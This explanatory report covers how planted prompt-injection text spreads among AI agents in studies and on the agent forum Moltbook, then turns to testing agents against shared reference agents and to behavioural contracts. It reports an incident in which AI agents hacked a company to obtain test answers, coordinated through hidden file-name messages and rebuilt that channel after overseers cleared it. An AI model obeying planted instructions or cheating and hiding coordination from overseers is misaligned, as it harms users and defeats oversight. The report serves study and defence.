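In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that talked in random pairs. A malicious instruction planted in one agent spread to the whole town in about five turns with 10 agents and eleven with 50, but only when its text also tricked the system that rated the importance of memories. Otherwise, it died out after about three turns.

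In another test, Lee and Tiwari passed planted text along a line of agents that worked on a shared task. Labelling each message with the sending agent's name reduced the attack's success rate by only 5%. Combining the labels with an instruction never to modify the user's request cut the success rate to 3%, and combining them with a special symbol to mark agents' text stopped every attack. But Lee and Tiwari wrote the attacks by hand, and a program that searches for attacks might have found one that worked.

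### How far does it spread now?

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a chain of short conversations. An agent carrying a planted text talked to a clean agent, and the researchers then wiped both agents' conversations, leaving only their saved files. If the clean agent had saved the text and seemed likely to pass it on, it then talked to other clean agents. A language model had written the planted texts and repeatedly revised them to spread better.

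The first agent infected 61% of its partners with texts that asked for a specific action, such as creating a file with an advertisement. After that, the infection rate depended on where an agent had saved the text. Agents that had saved it in the file containing their standing instructions infected 55% of their partners. Those that had saved it elsewhere infected 17%, mostly because they didn't bring it up. Since 88% of infected agents were in the first group, the average was about 50%, and an infected agent would have to meet more than two others for the spread to grow.

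Planted text can work on models from more than one developer. The researchers refined most of these texts on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and the texts usually worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread them even when the researchers put them in its own instructions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. A model's general ability is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance. Each chain appears to have used only one model, so the study doesn't measure how text would spread through a mix of agents from different developers.

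Harmful texts spread less well than harmless ones, and agents with a task to do often failed to pass the text on. Agents also changed the texts by rewording them. One text that began by promoting American dominance ended up stressing how much agents depend on common computer hardware and software.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. The researchers then tried to overcome the warning on Haiku with more than 150 new texts over 15 rounds of revision, but none spread beyond the first recipient. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to remove the text. A deployer can add such a warning without help from any other company.

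The warning may be less effective against influence that contains no visible instruction. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment by Weckbecker and colleagues in which carefully chosen words in an innocent conversation shifted other agents' preferences for particular animals. Anderson considers this kind of spread much harder to filter or monitor. He also suggests that Papadopoulos and colleagues may have found the risk easy to contain partly because the ideas that would really emerge and spread among agents are hard to simulate.

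*AgentWorm* (2026) makes a more alarming projection, modeling 40,000 copies of the OpenClaw agent, each meeting five others per cycle. With MiniMax-M2.5, which followed the attack's instructions 84% of the time, *R* is 5 × 0.84 = 4.2, and nearly all the agents become infected within seven or eight cycles. Even if owners cleaned half the infected agents every cycle, 37% to 58% of the agents would remain infected, depending on the model.

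The projection assumes that the attack works equally well at every step. Papadopoulos and colleagues found otherwise on a copy they built of a social site for agents, where the malicious text had to spread through public posts. Some posts infected the first agent, but that agent mixed the text with other topics when it posted, and no attack that relied on posts alone infected a second agent. Attacks spread moderately only when the researchers added conventional malware that overwrote an agent's instructions. The *AgentWorm* figures are therefore more relevant to susceptible agents that message each other directly than to agents that read a busy public site.

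A developer can test its own model's resistance by writing the hostile messages itself, but it cannot determine how far text will spread among other developers' agents. If a share *v* of all agents is immune, each infected agent produces *kp*(1 − *v*) new infections. With *AgentWorm*'s figure of 4.2 for *kp*, growth stops only when *v* exceeds 1 − 1/4.2, or about 76%. If three developers had equal shares of the market and two made their agents fully immune, about 67% of agents would be immune, and the text could still spread slowly among the third developer's agents.

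### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

The best public evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. People configure the agents and can post through the agents' accounts, so not every post comes from an AI. Fortune (2026) warned in early February that planted instructions could spread there on a mass scale because agents continuously read and build on one another's posts.

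Riegler and Gautam (2026), in Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, analysed 19,802 posts from 72 hours at the end of January. Of these, 506 (2.6%) contained instructions aimed at the agents reading them. In 60 posts, nearly all identical, one account asked agents to upvote a post and follow another account. Riegler and Gautam call such manipulation effective, but they did not measure whether any agent obeyed.

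*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) covers 228,684 posts over 17 days and classifies 3,378 of them, or 1.5%, as malicious. It also identifies 1,884 posts with planted instructions that two accounts, apparently controlled by one person, published in less than four hours. One of those accounts was also behind the 60 posts. The number of attempts on Moltbook therefore partly reflects one spammer's activity. Like Riegler and Gautam, 10a Labs did not measure how many agents the posts compromised.

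Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for actual spread in about 700,000 Moltbook posts up to mid-March, after removing another spam campaign. They found roughly 2,000 posts in which about 400 authors tried to start self-spreading messages. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted on a regular schedule asked agents to write in a particular forum and add the same invitation to their own posts. Some agents did so, but posting stopped soon after the seven accounts went quiet, so the invitation had apparently spread only one step.

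Crustafarianism, a mock religion for agents, came closest to being an exception. Posts about it continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down, though people may have written or prompted some of them. At least a few agents on Moltbook therefore obeyed planted requests, but none of these studies gives a total. A search of public posts would also miss an agent that obeyed privately, for example by sending its owner's password to an attacker.

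Bad behaviour can also spread without an outside attacker. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described an incident in which the company's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Anderson, the agents left one another messages in file names, used methods others had shared and cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared this message board without noticing it, and the agents later rebuilt it. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged misconduct that had already begun. Every agent in this case came from OpenAI, so the case shows little about how bad behaviour spreads between different developers' agents.

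### Why does each company see so little?

If planted text passed through several companies, each would see only a small part of what happened. One company might notice that its agent had followed an unfamiliar account, a supplier might receive an oddly worded message, and a carrier might find an unexpected request to an outside service. Each event could have an innocent explanation. The agent's reply may not reveal the attack either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which some attacks counted as successful only if the agent's response gave no sign that it had noticed the planted instruction.

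Suppose 200 companies each record 20 odd events a day, and at every company one of those events comes from the same planted text. No company has a good reason to pick out that event. If the companies pooled their records, they would find 200 similar events among 4,000, and the pattern would be much easier to see.

Reid and colleagues recommend requiring companies in a shared marketplace to report incidents to one another. A company that discovers the planted text could then warn the others before it reaches them, and they could search for the text and block it. The reports would need careful handling, because a report that quotes the text could infect an agent that reads it. On the open internet, however, nobody can require companies to report incidents.

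They also recommend *taint tracing*, in which software labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label as the data moves from agent to agent. If the carrier's agent made a strange request, the request's label might show that it drew on a Moltbook post that another company's agent had read. Investigators could then find the source without first combining three companies' logs. A company could also require a person's approval before its agent spends money based on text from an unknown source.

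Language models make this harder because nobody can easily tell which of the texts an agent read influenced its answer. A cautious system would label the answer with the origins of everything the agent read, but after several exchanges almost every message would carry a long list. The labels also help only if each company preserves those it receives. Without such cooperation, a company can still reduce its own risk by having outside text first read and paraphrased by an agent that cannot take actions. Paraphrasing can disrupt a planted instruction before it reaches an agent that can spend money or contact other companies.

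## Can each developer test against shared reference agents instead of against every rival?

Developers can test against shared reference agents instead of every rival, but only if the references are well chosen and passing requires more than not failing. Engineers can meet both conditions for simple machines, such as cars braking in a line, but it is not yet clear how to meet them for language-model agents.

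Shared reference agents would greatly reduce the number of pairs each developer has to test. If six developers have five models each, each developer has 125 pairs to test with rivals' models. With ten reference agents it would have 50, and that number would not grow when a rival released a new model. Reid and colleagues describe a fallback in which each deployer invents its own counterparties. Shared agents would improve on this because every developer would test against the same ones.

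Li and colleagues at ETH Zurich worked out when such tests are enough. They assume that a regulator publishes the reference agents, which they call the *seed*, and that each developer tests its own agents against the seed without contacting any other developer.

### Why isn't an ordinary pass enough?

Suppose each agent is a point on a line, and two agents are safe together if they lie within 10 of each other. The regulator publishes one reference agent at 0. One developer builds an agent at +8 and another builds one at −8. Both pass because they are within 10 of the reference, but they are 16 apart, so they are not safe together.

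The same thing can happen on the road if the only reference is a car that pulls off whenever another car approaches. Neither a car that keeps left nor one that keeps right would ever hit it, but those two cars could collide head-on. Similarly, two trading agents that understand "authorised" differently could both deal smoothly with a reference agent that never uses the word, yet misunderstand each other.

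### Which agents are safe with everyone else's?

A set of agents is *compatible* if no group drawn from it can produce an unacceptable outcome, regardless of the agents' order or how many copies of each are in the group. Someone must first list the unacceptable outcomes, such as a crash or an unauthorised charge. The reference agents must themselves be compatible.

A compatible set is *maximal* if adding any other agent would make it incompatible. On the line, the maximal compatible sets are the stretches of length exactly 10, such as the one from −2 to 8. On the road, the cars that keep left form one maximal set and those that keep right form another, so each set amounts to a convention.

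An agent is *future-proof* if it can join any compatible set that contains the reference agents and leave that set compatible. It therefore has to work with every convention that the references still allow. Li and colleagues prove that, for a set of reference agents *F*₀,

future-proof agents = agents that belong to every maximal compatible set containing *F*₀.

Each agent that passes the ordinary test belongs to at least one of these sets, but two such agents may belong to different sets, which is why +8 and −8 can both pass.

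Conversely, an agent that belongs to every maximal compatible set containing the references can safely join any compatible set that contains them. We can extend any compatible set that contains the references by adding agents until no more fit. The result is maximal, so it includes the agent. Every subset of a compatible set is compatible, so the original set plus the agent is compatible too.

Suppose instead that an agent is future-proof, and take any maximal compatible set that contains the references. By the definition of future-proof, the agent can safely join this set. But no agent outside a maximal set can safely join it, so the agent must already be a member.

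The theorem guarantees that two developers' future-proof agents always share a maximal compatible set, so they are safe together even if nobody has tested them with each other.

### Why do more reference agents help?

Adding a reference makes the ordinary test harder to pass, yet it can make more agents future-proof. The line shows why.

| Reference agents at | Agents that pass | Future-proof agents |
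|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 10 | only 0 |
| 0 and 6 | −4 to 10 | 0 to 6 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

With a single reference at 0, an agent at 1 is not future-proof, because somebody could still build an agent at −10. Adding a second reference at 6 rules out agents below −4, so the agent at 1 no longer has to be safe with them. With references at 0 and 10, only one maximal compatible set remains, and every agent that passes is future-proof.

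In the road example, the regulator could choose a convention by adding a reference car that keeps right. Cars that keep left would then fail the test, and cars that keep right would no longer have to cope with them.

A regulator could also choose a convention by stating a rule. If every agent on the line had to stay within 5 of zero, any two of them would be within 10 of each other. This rule is a simple behavioural contract, and somebody has to spell out the convention in advance. Reference agents let a regulator start with the agents already in use and commit to a more specific convention later.

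### What can tests against the references miss?

A developer sees only how its agent behaves with the references and with copies of itself. If two agents give identical results in all these tests, the regulator has to pass both or fail both. When one of them is future-proof and the other is not, the only safe choice is to fail both.

How often this happens depends on what the testers record. With references at 0 and 6, an agent's distances from the two references give its exact position, so a test can approve exactly the agents from 0 to 6. If the testers record only whether each distance is within 10, every agent from −4 to 10 has the same record. A safe test must then reject them all, including copies of the references.

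Detailed records are therefore much more useful than a count of passes and failures. For trading agents, that would mean recording the messages and the terms of each deal, as well as whether the sale went through.

### Braking cars and warehouse robots

Li and colleagues applied the theory to a simulated line of cars that travel at the same speed with equal gaps. The cars differ in how quickly they react and how hard they brake. When the front car makes an emergency stop, the simulation records the smallest gap between each car and the next.

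Suppose the cars travel at 20 metres per second with 20-metre gaps, and each following car covers 5 metres before its brakes engage. Once braking, the reference car needs 40 metres to stop, a hard-braking car 30 and a soft-braking car 50. The reference can stop behind the hard-braking car with 5 metres to spare, and the soft-braking car can stop behind the reference with the same margin, so both cars pass when tested against the reference. But when the soft-braking car follows the hard-braking one, it needs 55 metres to stop and has only 50.

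A stricter pass mark solves the problem. When one reference car follows another, 15 metres remain between them at the end. A car is future-proof if at least 15 metres remain both when it follows the reference and when the reference follows it. The two cars in the example leave only 5 metres and fail. Under the full rule, a car can pass with a smaller gap behind the reference if it could still stop behind the hardest-braking car possible. In this setting, a developer can identify every future-proof car without a rival's help, because it can work out from the gaps how each car reacts and brakes.

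The warehouse study is less encouraging. Its robots move across a grid and share a route planner. A robot's design determines which of eight nearby cells it checks, and it stops if another robot is in one of those cells. The designs are otherwise identical, so there are 2⁸ = 256 of them. The researchers simulated groups of four to six robots in narrow corridors, with 360 combinations of starting points and destinations. A mix of designs failed if robots collided or took far too long.

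Only 38 of the 256 designs worked with copies of themselves. A developer that tested only with copies would approve any of those 38, but most of them don't work together. They form 96 maximal compatible sets, meaning sets to which no other design can be added. Most of these sets contain two designs, and none contains more than five. Of the 38 designs, 18 yield to robots on the left, 16 to robots on the right and four to both. A left-yielding robot and a right-yielding one cannot avoid colliding, so no compatible set includes both kinds.

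Which designs were future-proof depended heavily on the choice of references. One design belonged to six maximal sets that had no other member in common, so when it was the only reference, no other design was future-proof. Adding a second reference from one of those sets, which had five members, still made no other design future-proof. Adding a different member of that set instead left it as the only possible set, so all five of its designs were future-proof. The researchers could see this only because they had simulated the whole collection of designs, which a regulator could not do for agents that nobody has built yet.

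The warehouse simulation also recorded only whether robots collided or ran out of time, so all the designs that passed looked alike. A safe test could approve any of them only when the reference agents left a single maximal set.

### Do cars and power plants already work this way?

Car regulators already use something like reference agents. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The regulation describes three dangerous situations: another car cuts in, the car in front swerves out of the lane, or the car in front brakes suddenly.

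For a slower car that cuts in at constant speed, the automated car must avoid a crash if the time to collision is more than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. At a difference of 12 metres per second, that is 1.35 seconds, or a distance of about 16 metres. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The regulation includes two models of a "competent and careful" human driver, which separate crashes that an automated system should prevent from those it need not, as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains.

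These situations test an automated car against vehicles that follow a script, so they do not show that two approved cars from different makers are safe when both react to each other. A car passes if it avoids a crash, and that kind of pass mark failed in the braking example.

Another part of the regulation comes closer to what the theory requires. Makers must address *string instability*, in which each car exaggerates the speed changes of the car in front. If every dip in speed is 10% larger than the previous one, a dip of 2 km/h grows to more than 13 km/h after 20 cars. If each car reduces the dip instead, the dip shrinks along the line, whoever made the cars. A maker can measure how much its own car enlarges or reduces a dip, so this is a good target for separate tests.

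Power grids show that a shared convention can itself cause failures. A conformance standard from the engineering association IEEE (2020) sets out tests for equipment such as solar panels and batteries to undergo before it connects to the grid. Li and colleagues point out that such standards work in practice but don't formally guarantee that the grid will stay safe once many approved devices are connected.

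Until 2011, German solar plants switched off when the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, rose to 50.2. That is sensible for one plant, because an unusual frequency can mean that it has lost its connection to the main grid and is feeding an isolated section. But Germany's economics ministry (BMWi) explains in *Grid-related ancillary services* that plants producing about 9 gigawatts could have switched off at the same moment, while Europe's reserve could replace only 3 gigawatts. The government ordered grid operators to refit the plants. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calculated in *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) that even after German and Italian refits, generators with a capacity of 8.2 gigawatts would still switch off at 50.2 hertz, above the limit of about 6 gigawatts that it considered safe.

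Testing one solar plant, or even ten, would not have revealed this danger. The definition of a compatible set covers the danger because that definition includes groups of any size, but somebody still has to simulate the large groups. The same is true for shopping agents that all pause after the same news report.

In April 2025, a blackout in Spain and Portugal cut power to more than 50 million people. It involved both a poor rule and breaches of other rules. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes it to many interacting factors. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that, under Spanish rules, renewable plants helped hold down the voltage in fixed proportion to the power they produced. When their output fell, the voltage rose, which disconnected other plants and raised it further. Some plants also disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, so regulators need to check how approved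 equipment behaves after installation as well as before.

### What would change with language-model agents?

Language-model agents already use conflicting conventions, like driving on the left and driving on the right. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on mazes in which two agents each saw about half the squares and had to agree on every move. In one conversation between two copies of xAI's Grok 3, one copy wrote positions as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same either way, so the mismatch was not obvious. Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than alone.

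This is a problem for the theory because a compatible set must remain safe with several copies of each agent. If a model clashes with its own copy even once in a thousand conversations, it strictly belongs to no compatible set. Li and colleagues suggest counting only outcomes above a certain likelihood. But to be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure, and that covers only one reference agent in one situation.

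However, a language model can agree on a convention during a conversation. OpenAI's o3 began its maze conversations by specifying how to write positions, while the weaker GPT-4.1-mini did not. Davidson and colleagues found that agents did better when they established such common ground. An agent that asks what "authorised" means before it pays could work with sellers that use the word in either sense. *ConventionPlay* (2026) tests this skill in games by pairing agents with unfamiliar partners that support only some conventions, which the agents have to discover.

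Reference agents that never adapt would make an agent look better at working with partners than it is. *NestRL* (2026) tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 in a cooking task. It succeeded every time with partners that did not adapt, and did well when an adaptive partner could prepare any recipe and follow its lead. It struggled when it had to work out which recipes the partner could prepare. A useful set of references would therefore need some agents that adapt and some with hidden limits. According to Reid and colleagues, problems such as tacit collusion and deceptive bargaining arise only when the agents' goals differ, so some references would also need goals that conflict with the tested agent's.

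The theory also assumes a fixed range of possible agents, but the real range is open-ended. Suppose only agents between 0 and 10 on the line were technically possible. With a reference at 0, all of them would be future-proof. If developers then learned to build agents below 0, every existing agent except those at 0 would no longer be future-proof, even though none of them had changed. Li and colleagues show that new designs can only shrink the future-proof group unless the regulator adds references. A certificate for a trading agent would therefore need an expiry date, or at least a review whenever a very different model came out.

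Updates cause a similar problem because, in the theory, an agent with new weights or new instructions is a new agent. Under UN Regulation 157, the software relevant to a car's approval has its own identification number, so inspectors can tell which version they approved. A similar number for a shop's agent would have to cover both the model and the shop's instructions, which the shop may rewrite every week.

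The reference agents would have to stay unchanged between tests, which is difficult if they run on commercial models that developers update or withdraw. If the agents are published, developers may also train for the test. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that agents trained with a varied group of partners often adapt poorly to partners outside that group, and it keeps some test partners out of training. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built stand-ins for human players of the card game Hanabi. They let others test against the stand-ins on a controlled system instead of releasing them. A regulator could do the same with reference agents, although developers would have to trust a test they could not inspect.

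Somebody would also have to choose the reference agents, and companies would have strong reasons to influence that choice. Two car-industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, filed a paper, "Concerns with proposed ALKS performance model", during the 2021 talks on Regulation 157, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*. In the warehouse, the choice of a second reference determined whether three more designs could take part. If a regulator used the best-selling shopping agents as references, newcomers would have to adapt to the market leaders' habits, even where other habits would be safer for shoppers.

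## Can behavioural contracts make separately built agents safe to combine?

Behavioural contracts can make separately built agents safe to combine if the contracts are compatible and every agent follows its own contract. Software can check compatibility when the clauses concern prices, signatures or the order of events. It is harder to know whether an unfamiliar developer's agent will follow its contract, and a language-model agent can do so only with some probability.

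A *behavioural contract* is a technical specification, not a legal agreement. It states what an agent guarantees and what assumptions its surroundings must meet for the guarantee to hold. It spells out a convention that reference agents would convey only through examples.

### How does assume-guarantee reasoning work?

Behavioural contracts come from software in which several programs run at once and affect one another. Two programs with 1,000 states each can have a million joint states, and a third of the same size can raise the number to a billion, so engineers often cannot check every combination. Li and colleagues trace the idea to work by Jones in 1983 and by Henzinger and colleagues in 1998 on *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which lets engineers check each program separately.

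A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is an assumption about the surroundings and *G* is a guarantee. A component keeps its contract if

*A* ⇒ *G*,

meaning that *G* holds in every run in which *A* holds. If *A* fails, the contract requires nothing of the component.

Under the simplest rule for two components, the pair guarantees *P* if the first component guarantees *P* whenever an assumption *A* holds, and the second guarantees *A* whatever the first does. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves, for programs that exchange messages, that a suitable *A* exists whenever the combined system satisfies *P*. But the proof uses the second program's entire behaviour as *A*, which its developer would want to keep secret from a rival. In practice, somebody has to find a shorter assumption that both companies are willing to publish.

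When both components have contracts, engineers can also calculate a contract for the pair. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) gives it as

*G* = *G*₁ ∧ *G*₂, *A* = (*A*₁ ∧ *A*₂) ∨ ¬(*G*₁ ∧ *G*₂),

where each guarantee already counts as true in any run in which its own assumption fails. The pair guarantees what both components guarantee. The outside world only has to ensure that both assumptions hold whenever both guarantees do, so it need not supply anything that the two components supply to each other.

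### Two contracts for the bicycle sale

Suppose the shopper's agent and the shop's agent have these contracts.

| Agent | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper's | The checkout total includes delivery. The shop charges only that total, once, after the agent signs. | It signs at most one checkout. The total on it is at most $80. |
| Shop's | The buyer's agent signs at most one checkout. | The checkout total includes delivery. It charges only that total, once, after the buyer's agent signs. |

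Each agent's contract guarantees everything the other's assumes. If both agents keep their contracts, the shopper pays at most $80 including delivery, whatever the agents write while haggling. Neither developer needs to see the other's model or instructions to work this out.

Suppose a second shop adds a delivery charge of up to $10 after checkout. Its guarantees don't meet the assumption that the total includes delivery. If the agents agree on $78, the shopper may pay $88, although neither agent has broken its contract. Anyone who compares the two contracts can find the mismatch before a sale.

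The shopper's developer could fix this alone by having its agent assume only that extra charges stay within $10, and guarantee to sign for at most $70. The new contract assumes less and guarantees more, a relation called *refinement*, so it can safely replace the old one. However, the agent would then have to turn down a $75 offer that really does include free delivery.

The same calculation can run backwards. If the shopper must never pay more than $80 and her agent commits to paying at most $70, she must at least require that a shop add no more than $10. Engineers call this requirement the *quotient*. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* uses it to work out what to require of an agent that takes over part of a task.

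### When can each agent rely on the other?

The first two contracts are circular because each agent guarantees good behaviour only if the other behaves well. If the shop charged the wrong amount, the shopper's agent might conclude that the purchase had failed and sign another checkout. If the shopper's agent signed two checkouts, the shop might charge for the wrong one. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) points out that the simple rule for two components does not cover circular contracts.

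When each agent's guarantee depends on the other's, their contracts may not prove that either guarantee will be met. Suppose a shop's agent guarantees to ship the bicycle if the buyer eventually pays, and the buyer's agent guarantees to pay if the shop eventually ships. Both can wait forever without breaking their contracts. In logical terms, *G*₁ ⇒ *G*₂ and *G*₂ ⇒ *G*₁ are both true when *G*₁ (the shop eventually ships) and *G*₂ (the buyer eventually pays) are both false.

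The circular reasoning is sound if the guarantees are *safety properties*, which forbid something, so any violation happens at a definite step. Both guarantees must also hold at the start, and each contract must require its agent to keep its guarantee through step *t* + 1 as long as the other agent has kept its own through step *t*. If both agents meet their contracts, neither guarantee is ever violated. At the first violation, the other agent would have kept its guarantee through the previous step, so the violating agent would be breaking its contract.

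The contracts in the table can meet these conditions because nobody has signed or charged anything at the start, and each agent then reacts only to what the other has already done. Without that delay, both agents could fail at once. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends circular contracts to larger groups, in which each agent meets its own safety obligations while relying on all the others to meet theirs. Promises to pay and ship need a different solution, such as a rule about who goes first.

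### Could rival carmakers share one contract?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), proposed by Intel's Mobileye division, is a set of driving rules that rival carmakers could all adopt. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that no car can guarantee its own safety, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. But a driver who had to prepare for the worst from everyone else could never drive. RSS instead turns the legal duty of care into precise rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

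To follow another car safely, an RSS car keeps a gap of at least

*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*),

where *v* is its own speed, *u* the speed of the car in front, *ρ* its reaction time and *a* the most it might accelerate before reacting. The car assumes that the one in front brakes no harder than *B*, and guarantees that it will itself brake at a rate of at least *b*. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The gap must then be at least 29 metres. If all makers adopted the same *b* and *B*, this would rule out the earlier problem of the hard-braking and soft-braking cars.

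*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticised RSS because its rules had not been formalised in a logic that would let anyone derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly fixed this with a computer-checked proof that cars following RSS do not collide along the direction of travel. *Algorithmic Ethics* also noted that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts, so makers might have to agree on different rules for different countries.

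The proof holds only if its assumptions match real road conditions. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, warn that allowing for the worst variation in vehicles, roads and weather can make RSS much more restrictive, and that safety is sometimes impossible to guarantee. In the example, if a wet road cut *b* from 5 to 4, the minimum gap would rise from 29 to 40 metres. In heavy traffic, other drivers would probably pull into a gap that long.

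The industry standard IEEE 2846-2022 covers only part of such a contract. According to Li and colleagues, it lists assumptions that a car's safety model must make about other road users, but it does not specify how the car itself should behave or how to test it. So two cars that meet the standard may still be unsafe together.

### What if a guarantee holds only 99% of the time?

A language model can respond differently to the same message, so its deployer can at best say that a guarantee holds with some probability. Researchers were already working on probabilistic contracts by 2008. Suppose a purchase takes *n* steps, and step *i* goes right in a share *pᵢ* of all purchases. The chance that every step goes right is at least

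max(0, *p*₁ + … + *pₙ* − (*n* − 1)).

For 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the bound is 19.8 − 19 = 0.8, or 80%. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same bound for three layers of safety checks on one agent in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. The bound holds however the failures are related. If each step fails once in 100 purchases, the worst case is that every failure hits a different purchase, so 20 purchases fail. If the failures were independent, about 82% of purchases would succeed, and if they all hit the same purchase, 99% would. To guarantee 99% overall without knowing how failures overlap, each step would have to succeed 99.95% of the time.

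The overlap matters much more when agents are less reliable. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 retail and financial tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. In a third of the tasks, the first agent used a Mistral model and the second a Google model. The two agents kept their contracts in 62% and 63% of these tasks, respectively. Both succeeded in 58%, compared with the 25% guaranteed by the bound and the 39% expected if their successes were independent.

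When two agents tend to fail on the same tasks, a chain of them fails on fewer tasks overall, but the second agent is less useful as a backup. With models from different developers, both agents failed in 33% of the tasks, whereas independent failures would have produced 14%. When both used the same Mistral model, this rose to 36%. The correlation between failures was 0.92 for the same model and 0.82 for models from different developers, so using a rival's model removed only a little of the overlap. Part of the overlap may come from errors passing from the first agent to the second, but failures also coincided in smaller tests where the agents worked separately. All the models in the main test were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

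Bhardwaj and colleagues also set conditions for joining two contracts. The formats must match, the first agent's result must satisfy what the second assumes, and neither agent's rules may allow an action that the other's forbid. If the first agent makes a mistake and recovers, its result must still suit the second. If the probabilities of success for each agent and for the handoff between them are independent, the chance that the whole process succeeds is at least the product of the three. With two agents at 99% and a handoff at 95%, the product is about 93%. Two companies could each measure their own agent, but they would probably need a joint test to measure the handoff, because it depends on both agents.

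### How do engineers write and enforce the clauses?

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) divides a contract into preconditions, rules that must hold throughout a session, limits on what the agent may do, and steps for recovering from mistakes. Some rules are hard, meaning a single violation breaks the contract. For the bicycle shop, "never sell below $55" would be a hard rule. "Offer delivery before a discount" could be a soft rule, which the agent may break if it recovers within a set number of steps.

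Across 1,980 sessions with seven models, compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%, and the checks took less than 10 milliseconds per action. The contracts also detected five to seven soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. That comparison provides little evidence about rival methods, because the agents without contracts had no means of reporting such violations, as Bhardwaj and colleagues later acknowledged.

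In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write contract clauses about facts that ordinary software can check, such as which tool an agent called, for what amount, how often and with whose permission. A language model can draft the clauses from a company's written policy, and a person then reviews them in plain English. Before the agent uses a tool, software checks the proposed action against the contract. If refunds need approval and must not exceed $42, the software blocks a $50 refund even if it was approved, and reports the broken rule to the agent. It can also substitute a safer action or refer the case to a person.

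The researchers tested this on customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model checks each action | 24% | 98% |
| Contract enforced by software | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker Gemini model, written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contract still blocked 98%. A shop could switch to a cheaper model without losing this protection, although the weaker model also completed fewer permitted tasks. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and the system grew out of that company's software.

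The software also distinguishes a broken guarantee from a failed assumption, and treats other agents' actions as part of an agent's environment. If a shop left delivery out of the total, the shopper's records could show that an assumption about the shop had failed, not that her own agent had broken a guarantee. That could help two companies work out what went wrong without showing each other their models.

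These experiments tested agents with their own tools, not with agents from other companies. Xiao and colleagues leave combining several agents' contracts to future work. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no general method for verifying arbitrary groups of agents from their separate contracts. It also notes that some problems, including collusion, don't reduce to properties of individual agents.

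### What can't a contract settle?

Many important terms, such as "good condition" for a bicycle, are too vague for software to check. Xiao and colleagues can enforce only what appears in an agent's tool use, so their checks would miss a false promise in a chat message. A contract could replace vague terms with measurable ones, such as a dated record of the last brake repair, but a bicycle with such a record may still be in poor condition. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) allows a contract to accept a range of outcomes, including a refusal or a referral to a person. An agent could then meet its contract by asking the shopper to look at a photograph before it buys.

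Assumptions about unfamiliar agents are also difficult to verify, because their agent cards may be false. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a way to catch false declarations by testing agents on made-up tasks and examining records of what they do, though this can miss behaviour that no test triggers.

It is safer to rely less on the unfamiliar agent. The shopper's agent can refuse to sign until its own software confirms that the total includes delivery, and AP2's payment checks limit what a dishonest agent can spend. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes this further by proving guarantees about the shared system through which agents act, so the guarantees hold for every agent that uses it. This works better for payments, which pass through such a system, than for promises that agents make in conversation.

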